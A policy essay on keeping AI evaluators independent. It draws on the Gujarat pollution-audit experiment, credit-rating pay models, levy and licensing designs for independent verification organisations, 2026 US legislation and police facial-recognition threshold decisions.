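A small model makes it easier to compare remedies. Let R be the future income that a lenient report would protect, q the chance that somebody detects the leniency, and P the penalty if they do, including lost licences and lost clients. An evaluator who cares only about money gains by being lenient when

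R > q × P

Suppose an evaluator would gain £2m by misreporting a result and face a £5m penalty if caught. Honesty pays only if the chance of being caught is at least 40%, which is high for a test that few other people could repeat.

Random assignment and pooled fees reduce R, the evaluator's gain from a favourable report. If a central fund pays every evaluator a fixed fee and assigns evaluators by lot, a favourable report doesn't win them more work. R won't fall to zero, because the vendor can still offer consulting contracts or jobs. But if it fell to £200,000, a detection rate of 4% would be enough to deter a falsely favourable report.

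Re-testing raises q, the chance that a soft report is detected. If a second team repeats 20% of evaluations and catches half of the soft reports among them, q is 10%. With R still at £2m, the penalty would have to reach £20m to deter the evaluator from softening a report. If the evaluator had to soften five reports in a row to keep its client, the chance of at least one detection would rise to about 41%, assuming the checks were independent. Re-testing is therefore a weak deterrent against softening a single valuable report, but a stronger one against doing so repeatedly for a long-term client.

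A large penalty P is easy to write into a rule, but it may not deter evaluators when there are few of them. If only three organisations can evaluate an advanced model, a regulator will hesitate to ban one, and the evaluators will know that.

For a tax-funded body, R might be early access to the next model rather than fees. A developer that can withdraw this access has influence over the body, much as a client would.

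### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In an experiment in India, Duflo and colleagues changed both R and q. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

The system's written rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

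The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
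- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, the reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, and that 73% of all plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges took their own measurements, 59% of readings exceeded the limit and only 19% fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

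The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme, so it's unlikely that the researchers had merely attracted better auditors. This also suggests that auditors are psychologically capable of impartiality when the incentives favour it.

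About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the extreme values, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

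Duflo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the regulator used its powers. It issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just above the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where plants risked a serious penalty.

The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every treated plant got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They think the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors would still win business by being known as lenient, and without repeat checks they could take both the higher fee and a side payment. The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant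 and the benefits at $7,300, on assumptions they call strong.

Gujarat later began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software, introduced in March 2015, that assigns auditors automatically, while plants pay a fixed fee. The experiment had lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people rechecking the auditors' work might eventually collude with them.

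The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so bad that the result was hardly surprising, and that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors to smaller public works. A reform that removes 80% of false reports where fraud is routine may remove far less where evaluators are already fairly careful, and there is no sign that AI evaluators invent results on anything like the scale seen under the old system.

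Repeat checks would also be harder for AI models than for pollution. A second laboratory can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later, but a second team that breaks an AI model's safeguards may have tried harder or had better luck, so its success doesn't prove that the first team was lenient. For repeat checks to be useful, evaluators would have to record their effort, such as the hours spent and the attacks tried, and the second team would need access to the same version of the model.

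Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. A lottery among three AI evaluators would give much less protection, because a developer could cultivate all three. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor first has to learn a client's affairs, as an evaluator working with a developer's internal systems would probably have to. But longer assignments bring back some of the familiarity that random assignment removes.

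### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit ratings resemble AI evaluations more closely in one respect, since they are expert judgements by a few firms and nobody can check them by direct measurement. The evidence on who should pay for ratings is more mixed than the usual account of the 2008 crisis suggests.

Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.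 Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P could expect higher fees or where the credit quality was lower. This fits the leniency model, because a generous rating in those cases protects the most income for the agency or is worth most to the issuer.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switch but reached a different conclusion. A contract with the issuer should give the agency better access to private information. Agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those that charged investors, so Bonsall interprets the higher ratings as better informed. Both findings can be true, which complicates the design of an AI evaluator. A developer may show more to an evaluator it has hired than to one sent by a fund, so taking away the developer's choice could reduce the information the evaluator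 receives unless it has a right to that information.

A second rater seems to improve the first one's ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to cover it, even though the company still paid S&P. This is probably because inaccurate ratings became easier to spot, which in the model means a higher q.

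Having investors rather than issuers pay for credit ratings doesn't make the raters neutral. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's issuer-paid ratings were stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid ratings of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's issuer-paid ratings were less strict and no more accurate. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) reports an experiment in which raters paid by investors leaned towards their clients' positions, though less so when they expected sophisticated investors to scrutinise the ratings. Investors may also want inflated ratings. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) gives the example of institutions that want higher yields and need to hold less capital against highly rated bonds. A police force that has promised savings from an AI tool could similarly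 want a favourable evaluation, so making the buyer pay would not ensure a neutral one.

### Ways to fund an evaluator

Four established designs reduce the influence of payment on an evaluator's findings. They don't address the influence of a possible future job with a vendor or shares in one, and they need separate rules on access to information.

| Design | Example | What it closes | What it leaves open |
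| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General taxation | UK AISI, CAISI | Choice of evaluator, fees and repeat business | Dependence on the government's budget |
| Mandatory levy | PCAOB, which oversees US company auditors | The vendor's power to withhold money | Choice of evaluator, unless the fund also assigns the work |
| User fees | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Choice of evaluator | The agency's reliance on income from the industry |
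| Review ordered by a regulator | UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | The firm's power to avoid a review | Direct payment, and choice of reviewer if the firm appoints |

Funding an evaluator from general taxation makes it least dependent on vendors for money. But the evaluator then depends on ministers or legislators, who may have their own reasons to want a favourable result.

By law, listed companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB, the body that inspects auditors, and face legal action if they don't pay. People often cite this levy as a model, but the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. A similar levy for AI would raise q through inspections but leave R unchanged. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation when Congress was writing the law that created the PCAOB,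 but Congress didn't adopt it.

Kalkar and colleagues go further in their proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority would license. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, then select, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose one. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This proposal is close to the Gujarat package. A public evaluator that does its own testing could use the same kind of levy without needing a system for assigning evaluators.

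Koivula and Tlaie propose a gentler version in which companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19bn would pay about $10m, and one spending $100bn would pay $50m. Contributions would grow with the industry, but the plan relies on companies agreeing to it, and their own trade body would provide the first money. If companies can leave the fund, they can also threaten to. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, still relies on Meta's goodwill despite a legal barrier between them. Meta put $130m into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, but the board depends on the company for top-ups.

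User fees pay for the regulator's own work. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their clinical trials, and the FDA decides whether the product is safe. An applicant can't take its drug to a more lenient agency in the United States, so the credit-rating evidence doesn't apply directly. The risk is that the agency as a whole might grow reluctant to delay or discourage the companies that pay its staff. Kalkar and colleagues recommend the FDA as a model but offer no evidence on whether the fees have changed its decisions, which is the most important thing to know before copying it. Setting the fee in law and charging it whatever the verdict would at least remove the incentive to approve a product in order to be paid.

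The FCA can require a financial firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person" at the firm's expense. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer. The reviewer is more independent when the FCA makes the appointment, although one who hopes for other work from the firm still has a reason to be lenient. This design suits investigations after an incident better than routine testing, because someone first has to decide that there is a problem worth reviewing.

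I think the most promising way to make vendors pay for a public evaluator is a compulsory levy at a rate fixed in law, provided that no vendor's payment depends on how its product does in the evaluation. Some tax funding would still make sense, so that the evaluator wouldn't have to shrink if the industry's revenue fell.

### Rules on jobs, shares and side business

However an evaluator is funded, its staff may have a personal financial or career interest in the companies they assess. Other professions manage such conflicts with a mixture of bans, waiting periods and disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends the same mixture for AI: no direct financial stake in the companies under assessment, public registers of interests, cooling-off periods for people moving between auditor and company, and limits on selling other services. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone from an evaluation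 if they or an immediate family member held shares in the company, and would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they test.

The rules on shares and side business seem the easiest to defend because they remove a clear conflict of interest with fairly little disruption. An evaluator with shares in one developer can usually work on another's model.

Cooling-off periods are harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues note that US rules impose them in bank supervision, nuclear inspection and auditing. But these periods can also put off recruits. De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that a blanket ban is usually less efficient than a rule that depends on what the regulator reported. Such a rule might delay a move only after a favourable finding. It would be hard to apply well to AI, where one report often contains both favourable and unfavourable findings, and it would penalise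 people who honestly found little wrong.

Their argument is theoretical, and the warning about defence officers is one official's judgement. Neither shows how often people soften a finding because they want a job. The prospect of a job could even make evaluators look harder for problems, since finding a serious flaw is a good way to impress a developer's safety team. Given that uncertainty, a moderate waiting period for the people who lead an evaluation, with disclosure for everyone else, would be reasonable.

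Rotating evaluators limits their familiarity with a developer, but each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Rotation alone also did little in Gujarat, where auditors already had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports. For evaluators who work inside a developer for long periods, Charnock and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute for rotation, in which other staff from the evaluators' organisation, who don't work on the developer's premises, periodically review the findings.

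## Licensed private evaluators as an alternative to a public body

A government can also license private evaluators to test AI, require AI companies to use them, check their work, and withdraw the licence of any that do it poorly. The government then wouldn't have to outbid AI developers for all the engineers that testing requires. But the evaluators might put the interests of the companies they test first, and only a few officials would be overseeing them.

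### From regulatory markets to verification organisations

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) develop a version of this design that they first published as a preprint in December 2019. Clark works at Anthropic and so has a stake in how governments regulate AI companies.

The case for licensed private evaluators starts from two weaknesses in current regulation. Legislators can't turn broad goals such as fairness into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. Governments therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, which end up making political choices without answering to voters. The resulting standards may still lack technical detail. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has companies set their own fairness objectives and document how they pursue them, but leaves the technical work to each company.

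In a regulatory market, the government would decide what outcome it wants and private regulators would work out how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate and license several private regulators whose methods could keep the rate below that limit. Every car company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could switch between them. The regulator would write requirements and monitor data from the cars, and the government could authorise it to collect fines.

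An IVO has a smaller role. In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, it tests an AI system against criteria that other bodies have set and reports the results. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers then decide what to do. The two designs also differ on competition. Hadfield and Clark want companies to choose their regulator, while Kalkar and colleagues would leave that choice to an independent fund.

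Many of the people promoting IVOs have a stake in whether they are adopted. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations in the AI evaluation field, which stands to grow if evaluation becomes compulsory. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, found in a poll that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the concept. This result is weak evidence of public demand, since few respondents can have known much about IVOs before the pollsters described them.

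### How an evaluator would gain and lose a licence

Hadfield and Clark work through the example of testing whether an advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would judge licence applicants against a broad principle, such as whether their testing warrants "high confidence" that the model doesn't make it easier for non-state groups to produce certain toxins. The experts would at first decide case by case what counts as high confidence, and add more precise requirements as they saw more of the companies' work.

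Kalkar and colleagues would have a designation body license evaluators for particular kinds of work, so a firm qualified to test AI tutors couldn't automatically test hacking tools. The body could be a government agency or a nonprofit like ABET, the American accreditor of engineering degrees. There is no agreed way yet to certify AI evaluators or validate most of their methods, so the body would begin with things it can already check, such as expertise and quality procedures, and tighten its requirements later.

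Licensed evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan that specifies the version of the system, its intended use and the evidence they need. The fund would compare prices only among bidders with adequate plans and expertise. If the company refused to provide some of the evidence, an arbitration authority would decide whether it had to. An evaluator that still lacked enough evidence could report "insufficient evidence", so a company couldn't pass by withholding it.

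The finding would apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. If a police force used a model both to route safeguarding files and to help supervisors decide which cases to escalate, it might need an IVO only for the escalation decisions. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding shouldn't transfer automatically to another organisation or workflow. This is sensible, but a full evaluation for every police force would bring back the duplication that pooling avoids. A shared evaluation with a short local check seems better.

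The company and the designation body would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter statement. The company could then fix the problems and have the evaluator test again, or dispute the findings before a panel of other evaluators. Any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record.

The designation body would review some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that had drawn credible complaints, to decide whether an evaluator should keep its licence. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. One with serious or repeated failures would receive no new assignments and could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark's scheme relies more on results. A government might trace excess accidents to cars under one private regulator, or try to hack drones that another had approved, and then suspend or revoke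 the regulator's licence.

### The laws of 2026

American legislators have started to enact parts of this design. The table uses Kalkar and colleagues' review of the legislation and gives its status in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who licenses evaluators | Evaluation required? | Focus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No | Safety and risk, mainly of models |
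| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No one specified | Yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | No, voluntary pilot | Risks and harms set by the state |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Twice a year for frontier models | Catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Twice a year for very large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk |

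California has created a licence for private AI evaluators but does not require anyone to use the evaluators who hold it. Organisations that want to become independent verification organisations (IVOs) must show their expertise, independence and documented methods to obtain the state's designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029.

Conversely, Illinois requires large developers to undergo audits, but no authority decides who may carry them out. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. A developer could presumably choose an auditor with a Californian designation to show that it took this requirement seriously.

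Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs. A company that passes an IVO's evaluation can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a favourable finding could help it defend a lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them.

The federal proposals would combine licensing with compulsory evaluation. The Great American AI Act draft, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would also override some state AI laws and give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An IVO that was merely careless could lose its licence but could not be sued for damages. This immunity seems unwise, since Hadfield and Clark cite similar protection from liability in explaining how credit rating agencies failed before 2008.

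None of these timetables matches the pace of AI development. According to Kalkar and colleagues, leading developers release a new model about every two months. At that pace, a developer would release about three models between six-monthly assessments and six between annual audits. Auditors could still learn something useful about the company's procedures, but a buyer would often be using a version that no one outside the company had examined.

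Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, sets unusually clear grounds for revoking the licence of an independent verification organisation (IVO). The state could do so if the IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. But the bill would let IVOs choose which risks to assess, so one could test rigorously for minor problems and ignore serious ones.

### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a single Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for release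 in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA.

With only one such body, a developer couldn't look for a more lenient one, but the body would still depend on money from the companies it tested. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think the model could work but raise five design questions in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

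- On independence, they ask how to stop industry funding from shaping the body's decisions. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but critics worry that the public members' own conflicts of interest can shift over time.
- On national security, they warn that the body's findings could be valuable to attackers. Access to every leading model before release would also make it a prime target for spies.
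- On legitimacy, they doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by industry, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
- On access and talent, they note that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and that the private sector increasingly employs the people who can test these models.
- On measurement, they point out that evaluation has no settled science, and that a certificate for one moment fails when the system keeps changing.

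Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing up the work to protect independence. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing safety standards, while AI companies would fund shared testing tools and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. They would also tie companies' multi-year funding to guaranteed model access, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

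Under this proposal, because measurement is so uncertain, the body would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model's test results. This would avoid giving false assurance about an individual score. But a developer with excellent procedures can still sell a model that omits a nurse's note about bruising from a summary, so a police force would need separate evidence about its intended use of the model.

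### The September accord and the embedded evaluators

The White House has so far settled for a looser arrangement, a voluntary accord that President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed on 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised to adopt internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

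Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the industry's leaders had drafted the principles. Duball describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

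The companies agreed at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is awkward because companies can choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably check.

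The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An audit firm might also help design a company's controls and then audit them. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor asks for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits, and strict entry requirements could protect them from new competitors. Their concern is still reasonable, since a company that only has to hire "an auditor" can choose a cheap and superficial one.

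Earlier in September, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more ambitious promise to embed independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges, including access to models before deployment. Anthropic then partnered with Accenture, a consulting company, to build an evaluation practice.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies could solve some of the access problems that METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI. An evaluator who works alongside the staff for months can follow up on a strange result and learn which experiments are missing from the official report. But the company still decides whom to admit and on what terms. In October, Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a phrase that Kalkar and colleagues consider vague.

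A dispute over publishing the embedded evaluators' findings has already begun, and Kalkar and colleagues think it threatens the evaluators' independence. If the company can block publication, an evaluator with excellent access is in much the same position as the company's internal safety team. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as working instructions for an attack. Kalkar and colleagues would protect those details but give companies no power to suppress an important finding. In a voluntary arrangement, evaluators are protected from such suppression only if the company agrees.

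### What private evaluators might do better

The most practical argument for private evaluators is that they can pay more. UK AISI has to keep most salaries far below what developers offer, while a private firm can match those offers if its clients cover the cost. Hadfield and Clark also want to attract investors, arguing that venture capital could back several unproven testing methods at once and that governments aren't good at taking such risks. Engineers who built safety tools inside AI companies could leave to start their own firms, although they would bring the developers' assumptions.

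Private firms may also respond faster. Desai cites a new service from the American accountants' association and AIUC, a certification company. It combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests are more frequent than any evaluation in the state laws or federal proposals, though frequent tests aren't necessarily thorough.

Competition could also produce a wider range of methods. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators for facial recognition. Three check whether the training data represents different demographic groups, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one asks panels of people to judge whether it treats groups fairly. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company can choose one that several countries accept. Several evaluators using different methods are less likely to miss a problem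 than one central team, and they have a commercial reason to expose a rival's poor work.

These claims are mostly predictions, because no government has yet run a regulatory market for AI. The claim that public bodies can't develop good evaluation technology looks too strong, since UK AISI built Inspect, which outside researchers can use. Private evaluators' pay advantage matters less for evaluating everyday public-service tools.

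### When nobody can measure the outcome

Hadfield and Clark address the concern that companies will choose lenient evaluators. In their model, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because each must achieve the outcome set by the government to keep its licence. If a regulator were lax with self-driving car companies, its clients would eventually have more accidents, which the government could count.

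This answer works only if the government can measure the outcome. No one can count the biological attacks that a round of testing prevented, and a year without an attack is very weak evidence that the testing was good. So the experts in Hadfield and Clark's example have to judge whether an evaluator's work warrants "high confidence". An evaluator could lower its price by trying fewer attacks on the model, and the experts might not notice.

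Safeguarding summaries pose a similar problem because an evaluator could choose an easy set of omissions to test for. Licensing therefore seems less suited to general-purpose AI than to narrow tools such as face matchers, whose results an official can check against known answers. A public evaluator wouldn't win clients by testing less, although it would find the outcomes just as hard to measure.

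The market for testing frontier models is also small. Only six companies signed the September accord. If each company used one evaluator, and each evaluator needed at least two clients to avoid depending on a single company, there would be room for three evaluators at most. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition may fail when there are only two or three developers. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier, but these measures can't create more clients. Competition would be more realistic in evaluating particular uses of AI, because far more organisations use these models than build them.

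Most of the compulsory schemes, however, focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1bn in damage. That definition would not cover a tool that repeatedly left signs of abuse out of safeguarding summaries, no matter how many police forces used it.

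Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluators will become good at answering developers' questions while the organisations that use AI still lack the evidence they need. This is a fair criticism of the current bills, but not of licensing in general. Connecticut's pilot covers harms that the state chooses, and UK AISI concentrates on severe risks even though it is a public body. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones in which respondents saw IVOs as useful mainly for high-risk AI and rated a mixture of IVOs and other oversight at least as favourably as IVOs alone.

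### What the licensing authority needs

Hadfield and Clark cite two earlier failures as warnings. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 crisis. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems for the 737 MAX, and government inspectors repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate before two of the aircraft crashed. Licensing might leave a government with five or ten private regulators to watch instead of 1,000 AI companies, but it would still need its own experts to recognise when a regulator was failing.

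Some of the authority's decisions are political, such as how many serious omissions are acceptable in a summary or how much help with a weapon is too much. Someone accountable to the public has to make these decisions, because an evaluator that set its own pass mark could make the test too easy. The authority also needs technical staff who can spot a weak test plan and security staff who can check that evaluators will protect unreleased models.

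Repeating evaluations would take the most people. If private evaluators audited ten models a year and the authority repeated two of those audits, the authority would need roughly 7 to 67 full-time testers, based on Stein and colleagues' survey. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license IVOs. Its spring 2026 budget would cover the low estimate but not the high one.

Kalkar and colleagues don't want the designation body to run evaluations, because that would create a conflict of interest. They would pay another IVO to repeat the work. But with only three evaluators in the market, the one repeating the test would always be a direct competitor of the one it was checking. Officials who never test models themselves may also struggle to judge the evaluators' tests.

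Countries that already have a public evaluator would do better to have a separate agency issue the licences and the public evaluator repeat a sample of the private firms' work. The public team would keep its practical skills and need far fewer people than if it tested everything itself. It could also take over some of the work of a firm that lost its licence. If three firms shared the market equally and one lost its licence, the other two would each have to take on 50% more work. Without a public team to share that load, the licensing agency would find it hard to revoke any licence.

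## Independence from police forces that buy and use AI

A police force that uses an AI tool is not necessarily a safer judge of it than the vendor. The force earns nothing when the tool passes an evaluation, but it can want a pass almost as badly as the vendor does. It also has means of influence that the vendor lacks, because it holds the records the tool will work on and decides how its officers will use the tool.

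### How a buyer can bend an evaluation

Officials who have already spent money on an AI system have a reason not to examine it closely. Utah signed a $20.7m contract for a crime-detection system called Banjo, and audits later found that it didn't have the AI capabilities advertised, according to The Justice Gap's *Charity urges reform to curb police ‘AI wild west’*. A trial on the state's own records before it signed would probably have revealed this. After it signed, the people who could order a trial would have been embarrassed if the system failed.

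Even a police force that asks for evidence may struggle to interpret it. *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* (2025), by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, mentions a gunshot detector with a claimed accuracy of 97%, which an independent review put at 14%. Such a wide gap suggests the two figures measured different things. A force without technical staff may not know to ask what the 97% was a percentage of.

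A force that has been promised savings has a strong reason to measure officer hours. The policing researcher Bland argues in *Beyond Responsible AI* that a tool can save time while weakening the quality of decisions. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports, for example, that AI-written witness statements were harder to read than the average officer's, and that the software sometimes invented content during the first phase of the work. A force that only timed its officers would have missed both problems.

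The force also controls the data. An outside evaluator can't collect safeguarding files or custody records itself, so it depends on the force for a sample, and the force could select its best-kept records. The force may also decide that there is nothing to review. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026) describes risk-scoring models that Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council built from a database covering more than 90% of Bristol's population. The police said that an ethics group reviewed their AI systems, but a 2023 records request showed that the group had never met, because the force had identified no model with potential ethical issues. The police and council later shut down two of the models, whose scores had proved inaccurate.

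Finally, the deployer chooses the settings. British police facial recognition is the best-documented case, and it shows that a deployer can make a bad decision even when the test was sound.

### What the National Physical Laboratory measured

A face matcher gives each pair of photos a similarity score. It returns a photo from the database only if the score exceeds a threshold, which the user can change. Raising the threshold removes false matches but also loses some true ones.

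The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested facial recognition under a contract with two forces that used it, the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, and the Home Office funded the tests. The Met said the results gave it the confidence to resume live facial recognition after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The laboratory also found that false matches increased at lower thresholds and became significantly unbalanced between demographic groups. A force that lowers its threshold therefore can't rely on a fair result from a higher one.

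The Home Office commissioned the evaluation of the Cognitec software on the Police National Database, which it provides together with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the chief officers' national body. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), it commissioned the work in winter 2023 to help police understand and reduce bias and to inform future investment.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the laboratory's test, which used photos of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and about 180,000 custody photos from the Metropolitan Police. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

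| Threshold | Searches that found the true match | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The false match columns show percentages of the searches for people who were not in the database. At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a difference not visible in the combined figure of 5.5%. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%). At 0.85, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software missed about one true match in twelve.

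A false match puts someone at risk whose photo is already in the database and who looks like the person in the search image. Most people who are falsely matched belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search image, so a high false match rate for Black women mainly exposes other Black women to suspicion.

The police supplied the test photos and the Home Office commissioned the work, but the laboratory followed international standards and reported results that reflected badly on both. There is no sign that anyone distorted the measurements, though the deployers did exert influence afterwards.

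### How the threshold went up and came down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that the software was now giving them too few leads, and the threshold was lowered again after about a month.

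The forces had a serious argument, because 42 in every hundred searches no longer produced a possible suspect when they previously would have, and some of those suspects may have committed serious crimes. But to judge the trade-off, someone had to find out how many of those 42 searches would have produced a true match.

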